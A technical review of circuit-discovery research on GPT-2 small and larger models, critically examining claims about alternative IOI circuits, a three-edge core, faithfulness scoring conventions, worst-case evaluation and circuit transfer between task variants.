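XOR also shows how a split can make a task trivial. The correct output is 1 for the inputs 01 and 10, and 0 for 00 and 11. If a researcher separates the inputs by their correct output, a circuit that always returns 1 is perfect on one part, and a circuit that always returns 0 is perfect on the other. Neither circuit can compute XOR, alone or combined with the other, because both ignore the inputs. The components the network needs to compare its inputs would look necessary on the pooled data but unnecessary on each part, and in this case only the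 pooled result would describe how the network computes XOR.

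## Exclusion experiments that forbid components and search again

An ablation shows how a model performs without a component when the rest of the model is unchanged. To test whether the component is necessary, a researcher has to search for a new circuit that excludes it.

Chen and colleagues ran this experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small. They identified three edges that good circuits for the pooled prompts seemed to need, then found circuits for each name order separately that used none of the three.

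### A search that penalises reused edges

Their search adapts DiscoGP, the mask-training method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning*. Each edge e has an adjustable number l(e), and the sigmoid function σ turns it into the probability that the edge stays in the circuit. At every training step the method draws random noise, keeps or drops each edge accordingly, and sets the dropped ones to zero. Training adjusts the numbers l(e) to minimise

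L = L(fidelity) + λs · L(sparsity) + λc · L(completeness) + λo · L(overlap)

The fidelity term rewards right answers from the circuit, and the sparsity term is the average of σ(l(e)) over all edges. The completeness term rewards circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. Chen and colleagues added the last term,

L(overlap) = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l(e)), summed over the edges in earlier circuits

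where |E| is the number of edges in the graph. The weights λ set how much each term counts. The overlap term discourages reuse without forbidding it, so an edge can return if the circuit works badly enough without it.

With this penalty they found two IOI circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 distinct edges they contained between them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, so the circuits overlap about twice as much as expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues call the result close to chance. The components the circuits use overlap by 64%, but each circuit uses around 70% of all components, and random choices of that size would overlap by about 54%. The two circuits therefore differ mostly in how they connect the components.

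The penalty greatly reduced overlap. Without it, two runs from different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical agreement, penalised searches found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5–11% and had accuracies above 91%.

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised IOI search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. Without the penalty, the circuits from 20 runs had 20 edges in common. Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs do not converge on a common core.

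The results support the weaker conclusion that the circuits vary a great deal but stay within a limited part of the graph and share a few edges. The number of edges common to every circuit cannot rise as researchers add runs, and random sets of this size would probably share none after the third or fourth run. Here the number fell to 11 at the sixteenth run and stayed there, even though the search penalised reuse. Twenty random sets would also have covered about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as these circuits did. Chen and colleagues themselves describe such shared edges in an appendix as "highly robust or essentially indispensable".

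### The three-edge core

The recurring edges turned out to work as a circuit in their own right. Chen and colleagues took the edges common to all the runs, dropped any that did not lie on a path from input to output, and set everything else to zero. The 11-edge circuit still chose the right name on over 90% of prompts. Eleven edges have only 2,048 subsets, few enough to search exhaustively, and the search produced a circuit of three edges:

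input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output

MLP 0 is the first MLP block. This chain scored 86.7% by itself.

Surprisingly, the only attention head in the three-edge core is 10.7. Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover, which attends to the receiver's name and lowers its score. After they removed the other negative head from their circuit, removing 10.7 as well raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

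The wiring suggests an explanation, though it is an inference from the two papers and not a result that either reports. No edge in the core reaches the head's query or key input. Those inputs are therefore the same at every position, and the head has to spread its attention evenly over the whole prompt. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it reads "John" twice and "Mary" once. Since it lowers the score of each name it reads, "John" loses about twice as much and "Mary" comes out ahead. If reading a name n with full attention lowers its logit by s(n), and the prompt has T tokens, then

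logit(Mary) − logit(John) ≈ (2 · s(John) − s(Mary)) / T

This calculation ignores the model's final normalisation and the influence of other words. The result is positive unless the head suppresses "Mary" more than twice as strongly as "John". Such cases could account for some of the 13% of prompts that the core gets wrong.

An earlier test by Wang and colleagues used almost the same method. They took each name's representation after the first MLP block and multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a head writes. When they reversed the sign of the result for the negative heads, the name was among the top five output tokens 98% of the time, so these heads lower the logits of the names they read.

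If this explanation is right, the core picks the name that occurs less often. That rule works equally well for ABBA and BABA, but it doesn't identify a receiver. It would perform at chance on prompts that mention both names twice, such as those with an extra sentence about Mary between the two clauses. Wang and colleagues found that the full model still ranks the receiver above the giver on about 77% of such prompts. The core might not complete an ordinary prompt with "Mary" either, since it lowers her score too and could leave unrelated words with the highest scores. The accuracy measure wouldn't detect this because it compares only the two names.

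### Forbidding the core

The core consists of three edges shared by all 20 circuits. When Chen and colleagues deleted these edges from each circuit, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, roughly chance. This shows that the circuits relied on the core, but the test did not include a new search for a substitute.

They therefore forbade the three edges from the start and searched again on the pooled prompts. No circuit from these searches scored above 80% accuracy, whereas the worst of the 20 penalised circuits had scored 98.8%.

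Then they split the prompts by name order and repeated the search with the same three edges forbidden. On ABBA alone and on BABA alone, the search found circuits they describe as highly functional, each with less than 3.5% of the model's edges. They conclude that the core looks indispensable only when IOI is treated as a single task.

The split was coarse, since each half still pooled fifteen sentence frames. The result also comes from one task in one model. Chen and colleagues repeated the 20-run comparison on Pythia-160M, another small language model, but its IOI circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy.

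To see how the full model depends on the core, they also removed its edges from GPT-2 small and left everything else in place:

| Edges removed | Accuracy on pooled IOI |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → value input of 10.7 | 99.9% |
| 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The first figure is 100% because the researchers kept only prompts that the model gets right.

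Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves a circuit that scores at least 99.8% on the pooled prompts, so none of the three is indispensable when circuit size is unlimited, even before the task is split. Chen and colleagues state that searches for small circuits also succeed with any one of the edges removed, but they give no scores with that statement.

The pooled evidence is against the other claim, that the set is not needed. The full model fails when it loses two of the edges, and the search failed when it could use none of them. Only the split results show good circuits without the whole set. The finding that no edge is individually indispensable does not show that the pooled task can be done without the core.

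The failed search suggests that a small pooled circuit needs at least one of the three core edges, but it doesn't establish how many. Searches that forbid two of the edges at a time could show whether one is enough.

Ablating one of the three edges does almost nothing, even though they form a chain. If only the chain mattered, ablating one edge would do as much damage as ablating all three. The edges must therefore also matter through other routes. The first edge supplies MLP 0, whose output goes to every later layer, and the last carries what head 10.7 has read from any source.

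Small losses could add up until they change the answer, and accuracy would not show them until the second removal. That is hard to believe for the last two edges, though. Once head 10.7's link to the output is removed, the head can affect the answer only through the few components after it. Yet also removing one of its many value inputs lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. Chen and colleagues do not explain this drop in their discussion, and logit differences for the same ablations would make it easier to interpret.

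An accuracy of 31% is well below chance, so the damaged model usually favours the wrong name. Wang and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they knocked out all of MLP 0, the only MLP block whose removal alone did serious harm. A model that is wrong this consistently still distinguishes the two names, so removing the core reversed its preference without removing the information that the preference depends on.

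### The position shortcut

A circuit found on ABBA prompts alone could be a position shortcut that always repeats the first name. The search rewards right answers only on the prompts it receives, so it does not penalize this shortcut.

A shortcut could find the answer by its position relative to "and", without counting from the start of the sentence. All fifteen frames join the two names with "and", so the answer is the name before it in every ABBA prompt and the name after it in every BABA prompt. GPT-2 small has components suited to such a rule. Wang and colleagues identified heads 2.2 and 4.11 as previous-token heads, which could mark the name after "and", and they identified other heads that copy names to the output.

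One check is to run the ABBA circuit on BABA prompts. If it only repeats the first name, its accuracy should fall to about zero, while a circuit that identifies the receiver should stay well above 50%. Another check is to run the union of the ABBA and BABA circuits on the pooled prompts. The union would contain less than 7% of the edges and none of the core. If it worked, a circuit of that size could perform the pooled task without the core.

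Chen and colleagues report neither score in their account of the experiment. They have shown that small circuits can answer prompts of one name order without the core, but not that these circuits perform IOI.

If the circuits do use position shortcuts, the split replaced one task with two easier ones. The pooled analysis would then have been right to single out the core, because counting names works in either order, unlike repeating the name in a fixed position. So it would be misleading to say that the split showed the core to be unnecessary.

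GPT-2 small can also use its ordinary IOI mechanism on ABBA prompts, so the search may have found part of that mechanism rather than the shortcut. The pooled search may have failed because handling both name orders without the core requires more edges, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It may also have failed because one of the forbidden edges, from the input to MLP 0, is useful for almost anything the model does, which would make every search without it harder. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

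### Can a learned mask build a circuit the model does not use?

A mask has one adjustable number for each of 32,491 edges, and the number of ways to choose 1,000 edges has more than 1,900 digits. Gradient descent searches these combinations for one that gives the right answers. The combination it finds uses the model's own weights but is a product of training the mask, so it may solve the task in a way that contributes little in the intact model.

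Yu and colleagues report that DiscoGP keeps 93–100% of a model's performance on a range of tasks with 1–7% of its weights and connections. A method should score well whether it locates the model's own mechanism or assembles a new one from the model's parts, so high scores do not show which it has done.

The three-edge core looks like an example of the second kind of result. In the intact model, head 10.7 attends mainly to the receiver and works against the right answer. Its query and key inputs are zero in the core, so it attends equally to every token and helps produce the right answer. The core therefore seems to use real components in a way the model normally does not.

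The training objective also affects how many different circuits a mask can find. Chen and colleagues tested this with the method from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, running it on IOI with two objectives:

| Objective | Lowest overlap between circuits | Edges common to all circuits | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the right answer | 6.4% | 35 | 98.7% |
| Match the model's full output distribution | 34.0% | 226 | 97.0% |

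They argue that the stricter objective makes circuits more alike by keeping edges that serve the model's general output rather than the task. But the same results would arise if rewarding only the right answer let the mask find solutions that the model does not use, because fewer of those solutions would reproduce all of the model's predictions, as the stricter objective requires.

Chen and colleagues' best reply to the objection is that circuits also vary under ACDC, which trains no mask. ACDC returned different IOI circuits when they changed the order in which it visited the heads in each layer. In the version that replaces removed signals with corrupted ones, 174 edges appeared in every circuit and 608 in at least one. Mask training therefore cannot be the whole cause of the variation. But those 174 edges make up about half of an average ACDC circuit, whereas the 11 shared edges make up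 about 1% of an average penalised circuit. The exclusion experiment, which supplies the evidence about splitting, also used only learned masks.

The completeness scores are another partial defence. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit of the 4.1% pair from GPT-2 small, accuracy fell to about 46%, so the removed edges mattered to the full model in some way. However, setting more than a thousand edges to zero might also damage the model generally. It would help to know how often removing a random set of edges of similar size and layout lowers accuracy as much.

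In the completeness tests for the split circuits, adding tens of thousands of edges to a working circuit lowered its score to about chance. The core alone scores 86.7% on an equal mix of the two orders, so it must score at least 73.4% on each. Because the search forbade the core, the core is among the edges left when either the ABBA or the BABA circuit is removed. These remainders contain over 96% of the model's edges, yet they scored only 49.2% and 48.0%. A circuit's score in isolation is therefore a poor guide to what its edges do in the model.

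A more direct control would be to train the same masks on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. If the masks reached high accuracy there, high accuracy in the trained model would be weak evidence that they had found a mechanism learned in training. The experiments above all used trained models.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The alternative circuits might not be a new finding, because researchers already knew that language models can compensate for lost components. The backup name movers in IOI are the standard example. Wang and colleagues identified eight of them, four of which behaved much like ordinary name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the giver, and one attended to the giver's second mention and lowered that name's score.

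Knocking out the three main name movers also changed head 10.7's effect on the right answer from negative to positive. Wang and colleagues did not know how the compensation works. They suggested that it might come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work without them.

Chen and colleagues also discuss the Hydra effect (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), in which another component takes over when researchers ablate an important attention head or layer. In their view, both phenomena involve parts that stay largely inactive until something else fails, whereas their own circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation".

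Running each of two circuits by itself cannot show that both are active in normal operation. If a circuit lacks the main name movers, the test sets their output to zero, which may itself activate backup heads. Researchers would have to measure what each circuit contributes while the whole model is running.

The removal results are evidence against a simple backup account. If the second circuit of the 4.1% pair were a spare for the first, the model should keep working after the first is removed, but it fails when either one is removed.

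But the same results count against two independent mechanisms. In Wang and colleagues' example of two parallel circuits, removing one leaves the task intact. Here, accuracy falls to chance when the first circuit is removed, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain. Either some of the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit once the first is gone. Testing the second circuit alone without the shared edges would help show which explanation is right.

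### The non-uniqueness theorem

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits for one task, which they call the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. Their argument has four steps:

1. Near the model's normal operation, treat each edge's effect on the logits as a fixed contribution for each prompt. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions, plus a small error. This step leaves out the normalisation between layers.
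2. List a circuit's effect on every logit for every prompt. With N prompts and m logits, each circuit becomes a point in a space of D = N · m dimensions. Divide the space into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits share a cell and have nearly the same effect.
3. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any one circuit. If a cell contains more than that number, two circuits in it must have low overlap.
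4. If the model's top answer leads by at least γ, and no logit moves by as much as γ/2, the answer stays the same. With a lead of 2, for example, each logit can move by anything less than 1.

The steps do not quite prove the conclusion. Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but they might both be wrong. The proof also requires their logits to be close to the full model's, which it assumes rather than derives from the counting. One repair would be to apply the third step only to circuits already known to be adequate. If there are enough of them, two must have low overlap, but experiments would have to establish whether there are enough.

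The counting condition also becomes harder to meet as prompts are added. The proof treats each attention head or MLP block as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and fewer than 2^156 circuits of any given size. Even with two cells per dimension, there are 2^156 cells once D reaches 156, for example with 156 prompts that have one score each. Beyond that, the proof's bound no longer guarantees that two circuits share a cell. Circuits may well share cells anyway, because similar prompts produce similar effects and leave much of the space empty, but the proof does not use this.

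Each additional prompt gives two circuits another chance to differ, so the argument gives some reason to expect fewer interchangeable circuits on pooled prompts than on one name order. This is consistent with the pooled search failing when the core was excluded. But adding ABBA prompts to an ABBA sample would raise D in the same way, so the theorem cannot explain why mixing name orders in particular would make the core hard to avoid.

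## Scoring one fixed circuit separately on each kind of prompt

Splitting a task takes the least compute when a researcher keeps the circuit found on the pooled prompts, sorts the test prompts into groups, and scores the circuit on each group. This requires no new circuit search. The scores can reveal a group of prompts on which a circuit with a good average fails, but like any faithfulness score, they cannot show that a component is indispensable.

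Differences between groups have to exceed sampling noise to be meaningful. Rai and colleagues estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing pairs of resamples from a test set of 200 prompts and comparing one circuit's faithfulness on the two resamples. For the median variant, 95% of the differences were below 5.6 percentage points. Sampling noise usually scales with the inverse square root of group size, so the figure would be about 11 points for groups of 50 prompts.

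### Name order and the order of averaging

Miller and colleagues split the IOI prompts by name order and, using the original kind of test (mean ablation of whole heads), found that the 26-head circuit scores consistently higher on BABA than on ABBA. They do not explain the gap, and the faithfulness ratio alone cannot explain it. Suppose the circuit has a logit difference of 3.0 on both name orders, while the full model has 3.3 on BABA and 3.8 on ABBA. Faithfulness is then 91% on BABA and 79% on ABBA, although the circuit does equally well on both. Reporting the circuit's and the model's logit differences separately would show where the gap comes from.

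The gap between the two name orders may also depend on the ablation method, as the pooled score does. The original test gave a pooled score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead of whole heads, the median rose well above 100%. The edge test is closer to what Wang and colleagues proposed, because they specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every token position. The score also rose with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the averages. Miller and colleagues compared the two name orders only under mean ablation of whole heads, so we don't know whether BABA would still score higher under the other methods.

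The arithmetic matters too. Let M be the full model's logit difference on a prompt and C the circuit's. One can average C and M over the prompts and then divide, or divide on each prompt and then average. Here are two invented prompts:

| | Full model (M) | Circuit (C) | C / M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 300% |
| Average | 2.1 | 2.1 | 195% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.1 / 2.1, or 100%, and the average of the ratios is 195%. Neither figure shows that the circuit differs from the model by 0.4 on each prompt. The two errors cancel in the ratio of averages, and the average of ratios inflates the second error. The sizes of the errors add up to 0.8, or 19% of the model's total of 4.2.

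The two formulas differ only in how they weight the prompts:

ΣC / ΣM = Σ [ (M / ΣM) · (C / M) ]

The ratio of averages is an average of the single-prompt ratios, with each prompt weighted by the size of the full model's preference. The same holds for groups of prompts, so if the model only slightly prefers the right answer on one template, that template has little influence on the pooled score, however badly the circuit does there.

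On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores from the average of ratios than from the ratio of averages, which Wang and colleagues had used. Both conventions remain in use. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, averages the single-prompt ratios. A difference between two published scores may therefore come from the formula alone.

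### When the model's own effect is close to zero

The IOI circuit's scores also vary widely within each name order. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the single-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

The extreme scores have a less worrying explanation, according to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They define the effect Q as the change in the preference for the right answer between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, and measure a circuit's unfaithfulness as

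U = |Q(model) − Q(circuit)| / |Q(model)|

A perfect circuit has a U of 0. Each prompt had its own circuit search, so averaging over unlike prompts could not cause a poor score. On one template for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, most prompts had a low U with circuits of about 826 edges, but one prompt had a U of about 20. That prompt's U was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 at a larger size.

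U was usually high on prompts where Q(model) was close to zero, and the gap in the numerator tended to be smaller on these prompts. For example, if the model's effect is 0.005 and the circuit's is 0.105, U is 20 although the two differ by only 0.1. A very high U on a single prompt therefore need not mean that the circuit lacks an important component.

Wu and colleagues also asked why a circuit of fixed size does relatively worse on such prompts. They found that when the model's effect is small, the contributions of the most important edges shrink much more than those of the many minor edges, so the top edges make up a smaller share of the total. They call this selective contribution scaling and regard the resulting variation as largely benign.

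That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the model's outputs to within a small error. It is less reassuring if the aim is to explain why the model gives competing answers nearly equal probability on certain prompts, because on those prompts the edges outside the circuit matter most relative to those inside.

Wu and colleagues recommend scoring groups by the ratio of sums, which is equivalent to the ratio of averages. It gives little weight to prompts with small effects and matches how search methods average edge scores over prompts. However, it still lets errors of opposite sign cancel, as in the table above. A template on which the model's total effect is small can also get an extreme score under either formula.

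### Prompts on which the published algorithm should fail

Researchers can also choose groups that test a particular explanation. The IOI algorithm removes every repeated name and outputs the one that is left, so it should fail if both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with two variants:

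- DoubleIO inserts a short sentence about the receiver, such as "Mary was happy", before the giving, so that both names occur twice.
- TripleIO inserts a second such sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", so that the receiver's name occurs three times.

They scored GPT-2 small and the unchanged 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
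|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model does worse the more often Mary's name appears, but it still favours the right answer. Nainani and colleagues put its accuracy on DoubleIO at about 89%. This seems to be the mean logit difference converted into a probability (1 / (1 + e^−2.12) is 0.89) rather than the share of prompts answered correctly. Wang and colleagues counted correct answers on similar prompts and got about 77%. The circuit was almost always right on both variants, although it should have failed.

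Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's success to the way researchers isolate it. For the heads that detect repetition, the circuit keeps only their output at the giver's second mention (S2). Mean ablation removes their signals at every other position, including the signal that Mary's name has also occurred before. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive the signal that John's name is repeated but not the one for Mary's. In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second mentions of the two names. In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to John's. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking" and stress that it is a by-product of the knockout, not the way the full model solves the task.

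The circuit's high score is therefore poor evidence that the published algorithm works on these prompts. To run the test, the researcher has to mark which position holds the giver's second mention, and finding that position is most of the task on DoubleIO prompts.

Even in the full model, S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to John's second mention, which may be why the model usually gets DoubleIO right. When Nainani and colleagues restored the connections that carry information about Mary's repetition, 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, the circuit's logit differences fell to 1.62 and 0.97, and its faithfulness came to about 0.77 and 0.78. The circuit still used all 26 heads, and a new search found no other important ones. In this case the circuit had been missing inputs to a known mechanism, and adding them made it less accurate but closer to the full model's performance.

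Splitting DoubleIO by name order showed that the model and the extended circuit both did better when Mary's name came first. Head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads, attended mostly to whichever name came first, so Nainani and colleagues suggest that it helps determine which repeated name the model suppresses.

DoubleIO prompts repeat the receiver's name and also contain a sentence that ordinary prompts lack. An informal experiment from August 2026 controlled for the extra sentence by comparing 128 pairs of prompts that differed in a single word. One prompt in each pair repeated the receiver's name as part of a place name, so John and Mary might go to "Mary Park" in one prompt and "Cedar Park" in the other. The repetition lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84 across pairs, and reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%, or about one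 prompt.

The duplicate-token heads nevertheless responded to the extra "Mary", placing 0.53–0.57 of their attention on her earlier mention, compared with almost none in the control prompts. The S-inhibition heads still attended mainly to John's second mention. Detecting a repeated name is evidently not enough to make the model suppress it. The drop on DoubleIO was about 1.4, six times as large as with "Mary Park", perhaps because "Mary was happy" makes Mary the subject of a sentence, while "Mary Park" does not refer to a person. The 128 pairs came from eight templates and 16 pairs of names, so they are not fully independent, and the p-value of 0.002 overstates the certainty of the small drop. The experiment measured the intact model and did not score the circuit.

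### Searching for the worst cases

A researcher who does not know which groups to compare can start with the prompts on which the circuit does worst. For each of three published circuits, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For each of the million pairs, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two are identical. If the model gives one word a probability of 1, a divergence of d means the circuit gives that word a probability of e^−d.

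On IOI the mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of 0.6%. After "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top prediction was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them".

Much of this arose because any corrupted prompt could be paired with any clean one, so the ablated components often carried information about a different place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that the published algorithm uses neither the place nor the object. When they repeated the test with the same place and object in both prompts, the mean fell to 0.59 and the 99th percentile was 2.49, but the maximum was still 8.83. In the worst of these cases, the circuit often predicted the giver with great confidence.

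The worst cases can also reflect an unlucky corrupted prompt. In three of the ten worst cases listed for the matched IOI test, the corrupted prompt contains the giver's name, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its three names were drawn at random from a list of 100. In a second task, a small model predicts the next argument in a Python function's documentation. Seven of the ten worst cases for this task shared one corrupted prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even when that word did not appear in the clean prompt.

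The object in the sentence also seems to matter. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the IOI scores by object and place, the highest divergences varied considerably between groups, and the circuit did especially badly on prompts with "kiss" or "necklace". They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only when the gift is romantic. That explanation may be too specific, because the prompts included only eight objects, and "basketball" appears in four of the ten worst cases in their first test, as often as "kiss".

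The third circuit, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, did much better. With matched corrupted prompts, the mean divergence was 0.08 and the maximum 0.60. With unmatched prompts the maximum was 5.31, but even in the ten worst cases the circuit's top answer agreed with the model's. Divergence was high in these cases because they paired a late year, which allows few answers, with a corrupted prompt ending in 01, which allows almost all of them.

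A sample's maximum can only underestimate the true worst case, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also derived how many prompts are needed to estimate a percentile reliably. With 1,282 independent prompts, the sample's 96th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. Their million pairs are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent tests, because each prompt appears in a thousand pairs.

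### Prompts that the model gets wrong

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) splits prompts by whether the full model answers them correctly. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right. It reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Because there are only two possible names, the circuit answered the other 84.8% of those prompts correctly.

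Since errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, a pooled search might miss the edges that cause them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search. The new circuit reproduced 37.0% of the errors, up from 9.3%, but its agreement on the other prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The small share of errors in the pooled data therefore explains at most part of the original circuit's failure to reproduce them.

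Agreement is a count, so a denominator near zero cannot inflate it. But the model's errors usually have small margins, and a small disturbance can reverse a small-margin answer, whether it was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched each error with a correct answer that had a similarly small margin. The 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so small margins do not explain the gap on IOI.

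Small leads do explain some gaps on other tasks. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. The circuit did no worse on errors than on correct answers with similarly small leads, where it matched only 46.7%.

Zhang and colleagues had to run further experiments to find out what the IOI circuit was missing. They searched for heads to add at particular token positions and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2% for the original circuit, while agreement on the correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced 17–41% of the errors. A constant push towards the giver's name, set to lose about as many correct answers, reproduced 20%.

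They then examined the 137 errors that the extended circuit had newly reproduced. They replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object, and the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of them. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of these corrections were undone. So the object affects the answer partly by changing how strongly the circuit suppresses the giver's name. This fits the finding that the IOI circuit does worse with certain objects. It also fits what Wang and colleagues suspected in 2022, that meaning accounted for some of the variation they could not explain.

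The separate scores on right and wrong answers could not have shown any of this. A group can score low because the circuit is missing inputs to the same heads, as on DoubleIO, because the model uses additional heads, or because it uses a different mechanism. Zhang and colleagues chose the 63 additions because those heads reproduced the model's errors, but another set of heads might do so equally well.

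## Transfer experiments between variants of a task

Transfer experiments help show whether a model handles different variants of a task by different mechanisms, which a low score on one group of prompts doesn't show. The researcher finds a separate circuit on each variant, then scores every circuit on the other variants' prompts. If two variants share a mechanism, a circuit found on either one should work on both.

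Rai and colleagues ran such experiments on GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They began with a more basic test of what a standard search returns when half of the prompts come from one task and half from another.

### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

The experiments used four tasks: IOI, sequence completion, addition, and entity binding. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names. Addition uses prompts such as "10 + 50 =". Entity binding requires the model to remember which items go together. For example, if the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine".

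For each pair of tasks, they used EAP-IG to find one circuit on each task alone and one on an even mixture, always with 600 prompts. Each circuit had 5% of the model's edges. They scored the circuits on 200 new prompts from each task separately. In Llama, the results for arithmetic and entity binding were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
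|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. It even does better on binding than the binding circuit, so ranking edges by attribution score evidently did not produce the best set of binding edges for a circuit of that size.

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% were only in the binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. The search therefore seems to have joined parts of two circuits rather than found a general mechanism for both tasks. Because the circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit lacks 57% of the arithmetic circuit's edges. It still scores 0.92 on arithmetic, so none of the missing edges is necessary for arithmetic at this circuit size.

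High faithfulness is therefore not evidence of a single mechanism. A researcher who mistook this mixture for one task would get a good pooled score, and scoring the two halves separately would not reveal the mistake either.

The other mixtures gave similar results. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every mixed EAP-IG circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits tested on the other task scored below 0.30 in 13 of 20 cases. Rai and colleagues also ablated every edge of GPT-2 small for IOI and sequence completion, without using a gradient approximation. The mixed circuit scored 0.84 and 0.46 on these tasks, while the single-task circuits scored −0.15 and 0.14 on each other's task.

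The mixture doesn't have to be even for the circuit to perform well on IOI. When IOI prompts made up 30% of a mixture with sequence completion, the EAP-IG circuit for GPT-2 small scored 88% as high on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. At 40%, it matched that circuit's score.

The older EAP method reproduced the pattern on seven of nine pairs. One exception was arithmetic paired with entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on binding. It scored this low even though it contained 73% of the edges of the binding circuit, which scored 0.49 by itself. So counting the edges from each source does not show whether a circuit contains a working version of each mechanism.

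The size limit was also generous. Llama has roughly a million edges, so a 5% circuit has about 50,000, which evidently left room for enough of both mechanisms. Under a stricter limit, the search might have dropped one mechanism or favoured edges that serve both.

### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same kind of diversity within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants: 7 of IOI, 17 of entity binding, 5 of arithmetic and 3 of sequence completion. Some changed the number of items, such as IOI with three people instead of two. Others changed the wording or order, such as which box the question is about. A third group changed the vocabulary, such as by replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y".

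Whether a variant preserves the task depends on how we state the task. The passive IOI prompt ends "John was given drink by", and the answer is still "Mary", but she is now the giver. The rule "output the name that occurs once" therefore still gives the correct answer, while "output the receiver" no longer does.

They compared two variants only if they differed in one respect. For a circuit C(i) found on variant i and tested on the prompts D(j) of variant j, the shortfall is

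shortfall(i → j) = f(C(j), D(j)) − f(C(i), D(j))

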